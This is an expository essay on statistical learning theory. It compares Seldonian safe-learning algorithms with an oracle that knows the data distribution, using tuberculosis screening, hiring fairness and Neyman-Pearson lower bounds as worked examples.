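# The accuracy gap between safe learning from finite data and an oracle that knows the distribution

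## What a safe learning algorithm promises and what the oracle knows

A safe learning algorithm returns a model only when the training data show, with a stated level of confidence, that the model keeps some error or harm below a limit the user has set. Because of this caution, the returned model usually makes more errors of other kinds, declines more cases or earns less reward than the best safe model that someone with perfect knowledge of the population behind the data could pick. Statisticians call this imaginary chooser an oracle. The gap is the difference in performance between the oracle's model and the algorithm's, and researchers don't yet know how much of it better methods could remove.

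In tuberculosis screening, missing a sick person matters far more than testing a healthy one. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people in Uganda who were screened with portable chest X-rays. Software gave each image an abnormality score between 0 and 1, and people who scored above a cut-off gave sputum for a laboratory test. A cut-off that is too high sends sick people home untreated, while one that is too low uses laboratory tests on healthy people. At the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 0.5, the software caught an estimated 79.1% of people with the disease and cleared 94.8% of those without it. At 0.1, it caught 89.9% and cleared 83.6%, which means 112 extra laboratory tests for every thousand people without tuberculosis.

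The World Health Organization (WHO) sets minimum standards for such tools in *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests*. A high-sensitivity test must catch at least 90% of people with the disease and clear at least 60% of the rest, or 80% if no second screening test follows. With a cut-off of 0.1, the software caught an estimated 89.9% of people with the disease. But the study confirmed only 382 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.1% to 92.7%, so the true figure could be above or below 90%. The estimate also assumes that 0.1% of the people who scored below 0.1, and so gave no sputum, had the disease. If the share was 0.3%, the software caught only 74.5%. A safe learning algorithm has to choose a cut-off using this kind of evidence.

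### The promise

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave the promise its general form in 2019:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the entire training set, which here means all the X-rays with their laboratory results. The learning algorithm is a, and a(D) is the model it produces from D. The function g measures a model's undesirable behaviour, and any value above zero is unacceptable. In the screening case, α is the largest share of sick people that the user will allow a model to miss, here 10%, and g is the true share the model misses, minus α. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit; 0.05 is a common choice. A safe algorithm is one that satisfies the inequality. Thomas and colleagues call such an algorithm Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac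 Asimov's novels. The inequality can also be used outside medicine and classification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to language models, with g built from the expected harmfulness of their responses.

Both α and δ are small probabilities of something bad, but α is a share of patients and δ is a share of training sets. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier that may call at most 0.1% of malignant tumours benign. If a hospital collected a hundred separate training sets and ran the algorithm on each with δ = 0.05, at most about five of the resulting classifiers would exceed the 0.1% limit.

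The probability should range over training sets because a finished classifier either misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours or does not. Its probability of being safe is 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. A different sample could have led to a different classifier, so the guarantee has to apply to the training procedure. Thomas and colleagues show that it is not enough to require the data to support each candidate model's safety with confidence 1 − δ and then choose the best candidate that qualifies. Each unsafe candidate has its own chance of qualifying, and the search for high performance may well select one that did. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the probability of returning an unsafe model can reach 50%.

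### Why a measured error is not enough

An algorithm also cannot just pick the cut-off whose measured miss rate equals α. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020) point out in *Imbalanced classification* that the true rate then still has a real chance of exceeding the limit. For example, a rule that truly misses 12% of sick people, when tested on 382 of them, will miss 38 or fewer by luck about one time in eight, and so appear to respect a 10% limit. Rigollet and Tong (2011) conclude more generally in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* that, because true errors cannot be known, an algorithm can at best respect the limit with high probability.

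Safe algorithms therefore demand a safety margin, an amount by which the measured error must fall below α before they accept a model. Concentration inequalities supply its size. These are theorems that bound how far an average measured on a sample is likely to lie from the true average. According to the best known of them, Hoeffding's inequality, the true miss rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

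measured miss rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of sick people in the test sample. For m = 382 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 6.3 percentage points, so a rule would need a measured miss rate of 3.7% or less to pass a 10% limit. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

Small samples can make certification impossible on these terms. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, a South African evaluation of similar software, cites a minimum of 138 confirmed cases, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points. At m = 138, Hoeffding's margin is 10.4 points, so even a cut-off that caught all 138 cases would fail. Thomas and colleagues concede that such bounds tend to be overly conservative because they hold for any distribution.

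A Seldonian algorithm may return no model when the evidence is insufficient. Thomas and colleagues call this output "No Solution Found", and the user then continues with existing practice. An algorithm that always returned this output would satisfy the inequality but be useless, so ranking algorithms requires a standard of performance as well as safety.

### Three benchmarks

The most generous standard is the best unconstrained model, which minimises the user's loss with full knowledge of the distribution and no safety limit. If the loss is the overall error rate, this model assigns each patient to the more probable class. When a disease is rare, that can mean missing every sick patient. At 1% prevalence, a rule that declares everybody healthy is wrong only 1% of the time.

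The safe oracle over all rules has the same knowledge but may miss at most a share α of the sick. Researchers call the screening version of the problem Neyman–Pearson classification, which means keeping one error rate (the constrained error, or type I) to at most α while making the other (the minimised error, or type II) as small as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result, gives the oracle's form. For each patient, the oracle calculates how many times more probable the findings are among the sick than among the healthy. It then flags everyone above a cut-off, placed so that the rule misses a share α of the sick. This requires the correct ranking of patients and the exact position of the cut-off, both of which a learning algorithm has to estimate.

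Most algorithms do not search over all rules. They choose from a hypothesis class, a fixed set of candidate models such as straight lines, or cut-offs on one software score. The safe oracle within that class is the best member that respects α. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, measure learners against it. If R₀ is the constrained error, R₁ the minimised error, H the class and ĥ the returned model, then

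gap = R₁(ĥ) − min { R₁(h) : h in H, R₀(h) ≤ α }

A model that breaks the limit can score better than the oracle, which would make the difference negative; Kalan and Kpotufe count such a gap as zero. The Ugandan study suggests how much accuracy is lost by using a narrow class. When Sung and colleagues let the cut-off vary with age and sex, and held the share of healthy people cleared at 96.1%, the software caught 76.9% of cases instead of 75.0%. The gain is small and at the edge of statistical significance, but an algorithm restricted to a single cut-off could not have achieved it with any amount of data.

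### The losses on one line

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gives an artificial hiring example that is simple enough to calculate every benchmark. Half the applicants are in group A, whose aptitudes average 1, and half are in group B, whose aptitudes average −1. Within each group, aptitude follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a résumé score is aptitude plus noise with the same standard deviation. The algorithm predicts aptitude from the résumé score without seeing the group. Its loss is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and true aptitude. The constraint applies to discrimination, defined as the average over-prediction for one group minus that for the other.

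The most accurate straight line predicts a value equal to two thirds of the résumé score. It underrates group A by a third of a point on average and overrates group B by the same amount, which gives a discrimination of 0.67. Even unlimited data would not remove this discrimination, because accuracy and fairness conflict in the population itself.

Now suppose the user allows a discrimination of at most 0.1. Since the example specifies the whole distribution, the losses follow by calculation:

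```
0.66                                       0.88  0.91              1.00
|------------------------------------------|-----|-----------------|
|          price of safety (0.22)          |class|   gap (0.09)    |
```

The point at 0.66 is the mean squared error of the best rule of any shape with no limit on discrimination. The best rule of any shape that respects the limit has an error of 0.88, and the best straight line that respects it, with a slope of 0.95, has an error of 0.91. The point at 1.00 belongs to a line of slope 1. An algorithm might return that line if it required a safety margin of 0.1 and so accepted only lines with no measured discrimination at all. In general,

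total loss = price of safety + loss from the restricted class + gap

and here 0.34 = 0.22 + 0.03 + 0.09.

The safety limit accounts for the largest part of the gap, and more data cannot reduce it. The loss from restricting the class of predictors shrinks only if the designer widens the class. Only the last part of the gap depends on the algorithm and the sample size. Thomas and colleagues treat the line with slope two thirds as the best predictor of any shape, but a slightly curved rule does better because the two groups together do not form one bell curve. Without the safety limit, the improvement is only from 0.667 to 0.662. Under the limit, the loss from using only straight lines is about seven times as large.

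The gap can also be measured in other units. In screening, it is a number of needless laboratory tests. In Thomas and colleagues' 2019 simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, it is the reward forgone while the algorithm gathered the one to five months of data it needed to safely improve on the patient's initial treatment. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit both error rates at once and measure the gap in abstentions, the cases a classifier leaves undecided. When the two classes overlap heavily, even an oracle may be unable to meet both limits if it has to classify everyone, so it abstains too. The gap is then the additional share of cases that the learned rule leaves undecided.

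Outside artificial examples, the oracle's error rates are usually unknown. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) describes classifiers trained on gene-expression profiles of children's tumours, with 10,707 genes per patient and 41 high-risk and 123 low-risk patients in each training set. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the safe classifier missed 3.8% of high-risk patients, against a limit of 5%, and wrongly flagged 76.1% of low-risk ones. An ordinary naive Bayes classifier wrongly flagged only 15.0% but missed 30.8% of high-risk patients. We can't tell how much of the 76.1% an oracle under the same limit would also have flagged, because nobody knows the distribution of the 10,707 genes. A large gap is a reasonable guess with only 41 high-risk training examples, but these results can't confirm it.

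### Dividing the gap

Even with the gap in hand, one would like to know who or what is responsible for it. A working definition splits it in two. The statistical part is the gap that remains, on the least favourable distribution, for the best possible algorithm with the same number of examples and the same guarantee. In symbols,

statistical part = inf over algorithms ( sup over distributions ( expected gap ) )

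where "inf" picks the algorithm with the smallest worst case and "sup" finds that worst case. The algorithmic part is whatever a particular algorithm loses beyond this.

In the screening example, an algorithm can lose more accuracy than its guarantee requires. For one cut-off fixed in advance, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality allows at most 14 misses among 382 sick people. An exact binomial test, which uses the fact that each sick person is either caught or missed, allows 28 at the same α and δ. Both tests use the same data and give the same guarantee, so the stricter limit is unnecessary.

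Two further ideas make the statistical part measurable. The first is the VC dimension of a hypothesis class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis and usually written d, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A cut-off on one score can flag or clear a single patient, but given two patients it can never flag the lower scorer and clear the higher one, so d = 1. If the rule may also flag everyone below the cut-off instead of above it, d = 2. When d is finite, the measured errors of all models in the class approach their true values together as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. Without some such property, a search through a rich class could always find a model that looks good by chance. This is also why widening the class to reduce one loss can increase another.

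The other idea is the minimax rate, which is how fast the statistical part shrinks as the number of examples, n, increases. Halving that part takes four times the data if it shrinks like 1/√n, but only twice the data if it shrinks like 1/n.

The weakness of this division comes from the words "least favourable". On a particular distribution, there is no unique best algorithm to compare with. A designer who guessed the distribution could build an algorithm that proposes a single well-chosen candidate and uses all its data to check that the candidate is safe. It would beat every general-purpose algorithm on that distribution and do badly elsewhere. Many distributions are also much easier than the worst one. Kalan and Kpotufe mention the extreme case in which the two classes do not overlap. An ordinary algorithm may then have a gap far below the worst-case figure, and the subtraction gives a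 negative algorithmic part, which makes no sense as a measure of waste. The statistical part establishes how much every algorithm must lose on some distribution, but not how much an algorithm had to lose on Ugandan X-rays.

The gap has three possible causes. If limited data causes it, a finite sample cannot distinguish the best safe model from slightly unsafe ones, and every algorithm with the same guarantee must lose about as much accuracy. If algorithms waste data through loose inequalities or inefficient use of the sample, better procedures could recover much of the loss without more data. If the form of the guarantee causes the gap, a different guarantee could reduce it, such as a limit that holds on average, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as tighter but open to occasional violations.

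## The case that limited data sets the gap

Suppose two populations require different safe models but produce nearly the same samples. An algorithm cannot tell from such a sample which population it came from, so the model it returns will be a poor choice for at least one of them. This is true of every algorithm, so better methods could narrow the gap but not close it. The accuracy lost depends on how much two populations can differ before their samples become distinguishable.

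Kalan and Kpotufe worked this out for Neyman–Pearson classification, under conditions that favour the learner. They first assume that the learner knows the distribution of the constrained class exactly. In tuberculosis screening, such a learner would know what share of sick people each possible rule misses, so it could discard the unsafe rules without needing a safety margin. It would need data only to find which remaining rule flags the fewest healthy people.

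### Rules that separate three points

Even then, the worst-case gap is of order √(d/n), up to a constant factor and a power of log n, where n is the number of examples from the group whose error is minimised (here the healthy). This holds for the many hypothesis classes that separate three points. A hypothesis class does so if it contains two rules that both flag one patient, and each rule also flags another patient whom the other rule clears.

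In a diagram where a rectangle represents all possible patients, one circle contains the patients whom rule A clears and another contains those whom rule B clears. The circles may overlap, but neither lies inside the other, and part of the rectangle lies outside both. The three points are a patient in A's circle only, one in B's circle only and one in neither. Separate cut-offs for men and women are enough to produce this. If rule A flags men who score above 0.4 and women who score above 0.2, and rule B swaps the two cut-offs, then only A clears a man who scores 0.3, only B clears a woman who scores 0.3, and both flag anyone who scores 0.9.

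The simplest form of the proof needs only three kinds of patient. Suppose α is 10%, and 80% of the sick are of a kind that every safe rule has to flag, 10% are kind 1 and 10% are kind 2. A safe rule can clear kind 1 or kind 2 but not both, because clearing both would miss 20% of the sick, more than α allows. The healthy are all kind 1 or kind 2, in nearly equal numbers, and the learner has to determine which is more common among them. If it clears the wrong kind, its gap is the difference between the two kinds' shares of the healthy.

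With 400 healthy people in the sample, the average gap is largest when the two kinds differ in frequency by about 3.75 percentage points, or 51.9% against 48.1%. The less common kind then comes out ahead in the sample about 23% of the time, which makes the average gap 0.85 points. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller average gap regardless of which kind is more common. With 1,600 healthy people, the worst difference falls to 1.9 points and the average gap to 0.43. Quadrupling the data thus halves the gap, as the rate √(d/n) implies.

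The gap is larger for richer hypothesis classes because the learner has more of these comparisons to make. Kalan and Kpotufe's general proof uses about d/2 pairs of points, and the learner has to decide which point in each pair holds more of the minimised class. If ten pairs share the 400 healthy people, each comparison rests on about 40 of them, and the average gap rises to about 2.7 percentage points.

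A simple method achieves this rate by choosing, among the rules known to be safe, the one that flags the fewest healthy people in the sample. A better algorithm therefore cannot improve the rate in the worst case. But with its constants included, Kalan and Kpotufe's explicit upper bound on the gap is just over 1 for d = 3, n = 400 and 95% confidence. This is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. Their theorem establishes how fast the worst-case gap shrinks, but gives little information about its size in a sample of a few hundred.

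### Classes that leave little to learn

A single cut-off can't separate three points, because raising it only adds to the people the rule clears. When α is below one half, the safe rules in any class that fails this condition are nested in the same way. Two safe rules together clear at most a share 2α of the sick, which is less than all of them, so there is always a patient both rules flag. Since the class can't separate three points, one of the rules must then clear everyone the other clears.

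A learner that knows the distribution of sick people can therefore choose the most permissive safe rule. This rule flags the fewest healthy people of any safe rule, whatever the healthy population looks like, so the gap is zero even if the learner has seen no healthy examples.

Occasionally there is no most permissive safe rule. Suppose a rule clears everyone who scores at or below its cut-off, and a large group of sick people score exactly 0.3. Every cut-off below 0.3 may be safe while 0.3 itself is not, so above any safe cut-off there is another. The learner then fails to clear only the healthy people between its cut-off and 0.3. One such person in the sample is enough to detect the loss, and a sample of n people will probably contain one unless their share of the healthy is below about 3/n. The worst-case gap here is of order d/n, which is in effect 1/n for classes that do not separate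 three points, because their VC dimension d is at most 2. If the score can take only finitely many values, a most permissive safe cut-off always exists.

VC dimension, d, does not by itself determine which classes are easy. Every class with d of 3 or more separates three points, but only some classes with d = 1 or 2 do. For example, a class in which each rule clears exactly one kind of patient has d = 1 and is hard. Kalan and Kpotufe point out that in ordinary classification, the worst-case rate is never faster than 1/√n if the class has more than one rule. So a safety limit can make learning easier, if the learner knows exactly where the limit falls.

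That condition matters in Uganda, where the study by Sung and colleagues included about 52,000 people without confirmed tuberculosis. With that many, the average loss in a single comparison like the one above would be at most 0.07 points. But whether a rule is safe depends on the sick people, of whom there were only 382, and the theorem assumes that this part of the problem is already solved. Kalan and Kpotufe have in mind tasks such as malware detection, where the limit applies to false alarms on ordinary software, which has plenty of examples.

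### When the limit itself is uncertain

A learner that has to estimate the constrained error loses accuracy in a different way, as a short proof in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows. Suppose the safety margin τ is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's measured error is within τ of its true error. A rule whose true error meets the limit may still fail the safety test. Only rules whose true error is at most the limit minus 2τ are certain to pass, so the proof compares the learner with an oracle held to that tighter limit.

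For a single cut-off on a score and 382 sick people, a standard inequality gives τ of about 7 points. If the limit is 10%, the oracle's tighter limit would be below zero, so the comparison would be uninformative. Ten times as many sick people would reduce τ to 2.2 points and put the oracle's limit at 5.6%. This bound applies to one method, and another might need less data.

A lower bound can show that no learner can avoid such a loss only if the constraint is uncertain and the objective is known. Kalan and Kpotufe's second theorem covers the case in which the learner knows neither distribution, but its lower bound does not meet this condition. The theorem allows the learner to exceed α by a small amount, and the lower bound uses a constrained class for which this tolerance makes no difference. The loss still comes from not knowing the minimised class.

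*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) supplies what is missing. As in Rava and Gang's problem, both error rates have limits and the gap is measured in abstentions. The learner makes two lists, which in screening would be the findings it accepts as signs of disease and the findings it accepts as signs of health. It abstains when a finding is on both lists. A sick person's finding that is missing from the disease list counts as an error on the sick, and a healthy person's finding that is missing from the health list counts as an error on the healthy.

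Their upper bound comes from a learner that minimises the measured abstention rate while keeping both measured errors close to their limits. It abstains more often than the oracle by an amount of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, and its true errors may exceed the limits by amounts that shrink at a similar rate. The lower bound has the same order and applies to any class that has d ≥ 4 and includes the rule that accepts everything. It holds even for learners that may randomise or overshoot the limits slightly. These allowances matter because limits with no tolerance can force even an oracle to abstain on every case.

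The construction behind the lower bound has four steps. In a numerical example, half of all cases are sick, both limits are 5%, and most people have findings that reveal whether they are sick. The remaining findings come in 100 pairs, and the shares within each pair are as follows.

| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sick | 0.055% | 0.050% |
| Share of the healthy | 0.050% | 0.055% |

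The oracle knows which finding in each pair is A. It puts every A on the disease list and every B on the health list, which misses 100 × 0.050% = 5% of the sick and the same share of the healthy. Both error rates equal their limits. No finding is on both lists, so the oracle never abstains.

Next, Kalan and colleagues hide the labels. An unknown plus or minus sign for each pair determines which of its two findings is A, and the learner has to infer the signs from labelled cases.

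The difference within a pair is too small for a learner to identify its sign reliably. Out of 100,000 labelled cases, about 105 fall in any one pair. A learner that goes by the majority in each pair gets about 31 of the 100 signs wrong. In the proof, the difference shrinks like √(d/n) as n grows, so it always stays slightly too small for the learner to identify the signs reliably.

Finally, the wrong signs force the lists to overlap. Each wrong sign adds 0.005 percentage points to both errors, which brings them to about 5.16%. To get back to 5%, the learner has to add roughly four findings to the disease list and four to the health list. Every finding it could add is already on the other list, so it abstains on eight findings, or about 0.4% of all cases.

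Because the two limits are equal in this example, each finding in a pair appears in exactly 0.0525% of all cases, regardless of the sign. The learner can therefore calculate how often any two lists would make it abstain, but it cannot tell whether the lists respect the limits. All of the loss here comes from uncertainty about the constraint, whereas in Kalan and Kpotufe's first theorem it all comes from uncertainty about the objective. Either kind of uncertainty alone can produce a worst-case gap of order √(d/n).

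The rate again reveals little about the size of the gap. The proof guarantees only that, with probability at least one in five, a learner will on average get at least one sign in 128 wrong. For 100 pairs, 100,000 cases and limits of 5%, this guarantees excess abstention of about one case in eight million. The majority learner above abstains about 30,000 times as often.

If the rate holds in practice, halving a loss that depends on the number of sick people would take about 1,530 cases in the Ugandan study instead of 382. Finding that many would mean screening more than 200,000 people at the same yield.

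### How rare the hard populations are

All of these lower bounds concern the least favourable population, and one can object that real populations are rarely so difficult. The three-kinds example partly supports this objection. Its worst case is a near tie between the two kinds of healthy people, and the tie has to be closer for larger samples. If the two kinds differed by 20 percentage points, a learner with data on 400 healthy people would choose wrongly only a few times in 100,000. For any fixed population with a clear winner, the gap in that example quickly becomes negligible as the sample grows.

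Statisticians describe such favourable cases with margin conditions, which require that few people lie close to the oracle's cut-off. Tong (2013), in *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification*, applied them to the search over all rules. Let L(x) be how many times more probable the findings x are among the healthy than among the sick. The oracle clears everyone for whom L(x) is above some cut-off c. The margin condition is

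Pr( |L(X) − c| ≤ t ) ≤ C₀ t^κ for all t ≥ 0

where X is drawn from the constrained class and C₀ is a constant. The larger κ is, the emptier the region around the cut-off, and the less it matters if the learner ranks a few patients wrongly.

When the learner knows the constrained class exactly, Tong's upper bound on the gap shrinks like n to the power −β(1 + κ)/(2β + p), ignoring logarithmic factors, where p is the number of features and β measures how smooth the unknown density is. With one feature, β = 2 and κ = 1, the exponent is −0.8, so halving the bound takes about 2.4 times the data, compared with four times in the worst case. With ten features and the same β and κ, halving it takes about eleven times the data.

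Results for ordinary classification are also mixed. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) gives methods whose excess error shrinks faster than 1/n under a margin condition, and proves that the rates cannot be improved. But learning can be slow even with a favourable margin if there is too much else to estimate. According to *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025), when the classifier depends on a general Lipschitz function (one whose steepness is bounded), no method can achieve a learning rate with an exponent better than κ/(κ + p − 1), where p is the number of features. For eleven features and κ = 1, halving the error would take about 2,000 times the data.

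The speed-up also depends on knowing the constraint. When Tong's learner has to estimate the constrained class as well, the bound gains a term in the number of constrained examples, and the exponent of this term is at most ½ however large κ is. The reason lies in how Tong divides up the gap:

gap = loss from misplaced patients + c × (α − actual constrained error)

A wide margin shrinks only the first part of the gap. The second part arises because a learner with a safety margin stays below α by an amount of order 1/√n, and each point of unused allowance raises the minimised error by c points.

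Tong proves only an upper bound, but a short argument suggests that the cap of ½ is real. Suppose a cut-off misses exactly 10% of the sick in one population and 11% in a slightly altered version of it. With 382 sick people, the sampling error of a miss rate near 10% is about 1.5 points, so the two populations are hard to tell apart. An algorithm with δ = 0.05 has to choose a stricter cut-off in at least 95% of samples from the altered population. Even if it ranks patients perfectly, it will then do the same in at least about 70% of samples from the original population, leaving 0.9 points of its allowance unused.

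The best reply to the objection is that almost any population has a neighbour of this kind, so the loss is not confined to unusual cases. Even if near ties between rules are rare, a learner that must stay within a limit it has to estimate will nearly always leave some of that limit unused, and the unused part shrinks only at a rate of 1/√n.

A wide margin can even hurt the learner, which needs constrained examples close to the cut-off to locate it. Tong adds a detection condition that requires enough of these examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes this condition as opposing the margin condition, and says it is hard to identify simple assumptions that would guarantee it when the features are unbounded. Zhao and colleagues rely on both conditions in their theory for data with many features, and *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (2025) still uses a version of the detection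 condition. It is rarely obvious whether a given dataset satisfies either condition, since both refer to the oracle's cut-off.

### What unlabelled data can add

Unlabelled cases, such as X-rays without laboratory results, are often easy to obtain. At the extreme, a learner might know their distribution completely. Whether this knowledge would help depends on which quantity is uncertain.

Unlabelled data would help a great deal in Kalan and Kpotufe's three-point example. Kinds 1 and 2 are equally common among the sick, so whichever is more common among all patients is also more common among the healthy, and many unlabelled X-rays would show which kind that is. Unlabelled data would not help in the abstention example, because all the findings in the pairs are equally common in the population overall, and only labels can show which of them belong to the sick.

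Chzhen, Denis and Hebiri (2019), in *Minimax semi-supervised confidence sets for multi-class classification*, study a third problem, in which a classifier returns a set of possible labels and the average size of these sets has to stay at a chosen level. That average can be measured without true labels. They show that no method restricted to labelled data can beat a rate of n^(−1/2), even with an extremely favourable margin, while methods with enough unlabelled data can. The slow rate came from uncertainty about the constraint, and unlabelled data removed that uncertainty. Unlabelled data can't do the same for a limit on missed tuberculosis cases, because checking that limit requires knowing who is sick.

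Theorists have studied the value of knowing the unlabelled distribution in more detail for ordinary classification without a safety limit. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) summarises that, for problems with error-free labels, this knowledge does not improve the worst-case rate when the distribution can be anything, though the improvement can be enormous on particular distributions.

In their main example, there are 10,000 possible cases, and all but at most 100 have the same label. If all cases are equally common, a learner can look at one labelled example, predict its label for everything, and have an average error of at most about 2%. But if the exceptions make up most of the cases met in practice, the same learner does badly. Checking that the cases are equally common takes on the order of 100 unlabelled examples. A learner with fewer may be accurate, but it cannot certify that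 it is.

How much a learner loses by not knowing the distribution varies widely. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019) reports that, for a finite class H, a learner with only labelled data needs at most about ln|H| times as many examples as one that knows the distribution. For a million rules, that is a factor of about 14, up to a constant. For some classes, the factor is at least on the order of the VC dimension. For infinite classes, it may have no limit. Dughmi and Pour cite a construction in which learners that know the distribution quickly approach zero error, while any learner that does not know it does no better than guessing on some distribution, however large its sample.

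Dughmi and Pour therefore propose a more modest benchmark, which requires a learner to match only the error rates that one could certify using unlabelled data. A standard learner can do this, up to a constant factor in the error, with roughly the square of the number of labelled examples that a learner designed for the distribution needs. No learner that uses labelled data alone can do it with substantially fewer. If the learner designed for the distribution needs 1,000 labels, the standard one may need on the order of a million.

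The sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026), proves that some learner achieves the benchmark with no additional labels if it has about the square of that number in unlabelled cases. It also proves that no efficient method can do so if it can explore the hypothesis class only by asking which model in the class makes the fewest errors on a given dataset. Being told the distribution would not help such a method. A practical algorithm may therefore be less accurate than the data would in principle allow, and the statistical part of the gap does not include this loss.

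## The case that algorithms waste data they already have

The lower bounds in the last section apply even to the best possible algorithm. Current algorithms are cruder. *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Thomas and colleagues developed the Seldonian framework, says that the current state of the art "handles open problems with engineering hacks". If so, better procedures may be able to close much of the gap. The best way to judge this is to follow the data through one run of an algorithm and see how much each step uses up.

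### One run of a Seldonian algorithm

UMass's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the usual procedure. The algorithm randomly splits its data into candidate data and safety data. It uses the candidate data to find the model with the best measured performance among those it predicts will pass a later safety test. It then runs that test once, on the safety data, and returns the model if it passes or "No Solution Found" if it fails.

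In tuberculosis screening, each sick person contributes 1 − α to the test if the model misses them and −α if the model catches them, so the average is the measured miss rate minus α. The two conditions are

```
candidate selection:   mean₁ + 2 × t × s₁/√m₂  ≤ 0
safety test:           mean₂ +     t × s₂/√m₂  ≤ 0
```

where mean₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of these values in the candidate data, mean₂ and s₂ are the same for the safety data, and m₂ is the number of sick people in the safety data. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-test and is about 1.65 when δ = 0.05.

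The split protects the guarantee because the search does not use the safety data, so luck in those data cannot influence it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) used the same design to improve policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Recent work still uses this design. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) takes the split ratio as an input, and *TAME* (2026), which certifies the steps by which a system improves itself, separates its search data from its certification data.

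### What each step costs

Splitting the data reduces accuracy in two ways. Thomas and colleagues put 20% of the data in the candidate set and 80% in the safety set. Of the 382 sick people in the Ugandan study, this would leave 76 for choosing a cut-off and 306 for testing it. Testing on 306 people instead of 382 would raise Hoeffding's margin from 6.3 to 7.0 percentage points. Using only 76 to choose the cut-off would raise the standard error of a miss rate near 10% from 1.5 to 3.4 points, so the algorithm could place the cut-off less precisely.

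Nobody has shown that 20% is the right share. UMass' *Safety Test* uses 40% and calls the choice arbitrary. *Advanced Topics* lists the question as an open problem and suggests letting candidate selection use the safety data as long as the gain from a better candidate outweighs the wider margin.

The factor of 2 in candidate selection causes a further loss. Candidates that look good on the data used to choose them tend to look worse on new data, and without the factor too many fail the test. But the factor also restricts the algorithm to candidates well inside the limit. With α = 10%, the t-test would accept a cut-off that missed up to 22 of the 306 people in the safety data (7.2%), while candidate selection considers only cut-offs that miss at most 4 of the 76 in the candidate data (5.3%).

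Even with this precaution, many candidates fail. UMass' *Plotting* reports 1,000 runs at each sample size tested, from 32 to 65,536, on a toy problem that requires a mean squared error between 1.25 and 2. The share of runs that returned a solution levelled off at around 80%. A short calculation gives almost the same figure. With δ = 0.1, a candidate that only just satisfies the doubled margin has a cushion of 1.28 standard errors in the real test. With a 40/60 split, the combined random error of the two datasets has a standard deviation of 1.58 standard errors, so the cushion is large enough 79% of the time.

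More data would not raise this share, because the cushion and the errors shrink together. UMass leaves open whether the algorithm is consistent, meaning that whenever a safe model exists, its chance of returning a solution approaches 100% as the data grow. The calculation suggests it is not consistent when the best candidates lie right at the limit. In the same runs, the algorithm broke a limit at most 0.5% of the time, although δ allowed 10%. Each "No Solution Found" also uses up the safety data, because the next attempt needs an entirely new set.

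Better candidate selection can recover some of this loss. In 2015, Thomas and colleagues ran experiments on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With an exact bound, their basic method could improve safely on the initial policy after 900 recorded attempts. A second version needed only 400. It considered only mixtures of the initial policy with a new one, and chose how much weight to give the new policy by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the candidate data and checking on the rest). Both versions gave the same guarantee, so the basic method needed 500 more attempts because it searched for candidates poorly.

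### Confidence spent unnecessarily

Algorithms also lose accuracy by dividing δ among several tests. In the hiring example, discrimination must stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The 2019 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues tests each limit with half of δ, so under Hoeffding's inequality it requires 23% more data for the same margin.

Dividing δ between the two tests is unnecessary, because an unsafe candidate breaks the limit on only one side. The algorithm can return that candidate only if it mistakenly passes the test on that side, and running the test at the full δ limits the probability of that mistake to δ. The other test can only make a return less likely. The same argument covers any number of constraints on a single candidate, as long as the algorithm tests each constraint directly and returns the candidate only if it passes every test.

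Some constraints are hard to test directly, and for these the algorithm combines several intervals. In an interface designed by Stephen Giguere, one of the authors of the 2019 paper, a user can type a constraint such as

|MSE_Male − MSE_Female| − 1 ≤ 0

where the two terms are the mean squared errors for men and women. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each term and combines them by worst-case arithmetic. To bound the difference from above, for example, it subtracts the lowest plausible value for women from the highest plausible value for men.

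The two estimates are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at once. Suppose they are independent and equally precise, and δ = 0.05. Worst-case arithmetic gives a margin of 4.5 standard errors of one estimate, while a direct test of the difference needs only 2.3, so the interface requires almost four times the data. The interface can handle constraints for which no simple direct test exists, such as a limit on the ratio of two rates, but the constraint in this example does not need that flexibility.

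The 2019 regression algorithm also compares groups by pairing their members, and it ignores anyone left over in the larger group. With 900 men and 100 women, it would use 100 pairs and discard 800 men. If individual errors vary equally in both groups, using everyone would cut the variance of the estimated difference by 44%.

### Margins that ignore variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes. If they can differ by at most b, then

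Hoeffding margin = b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

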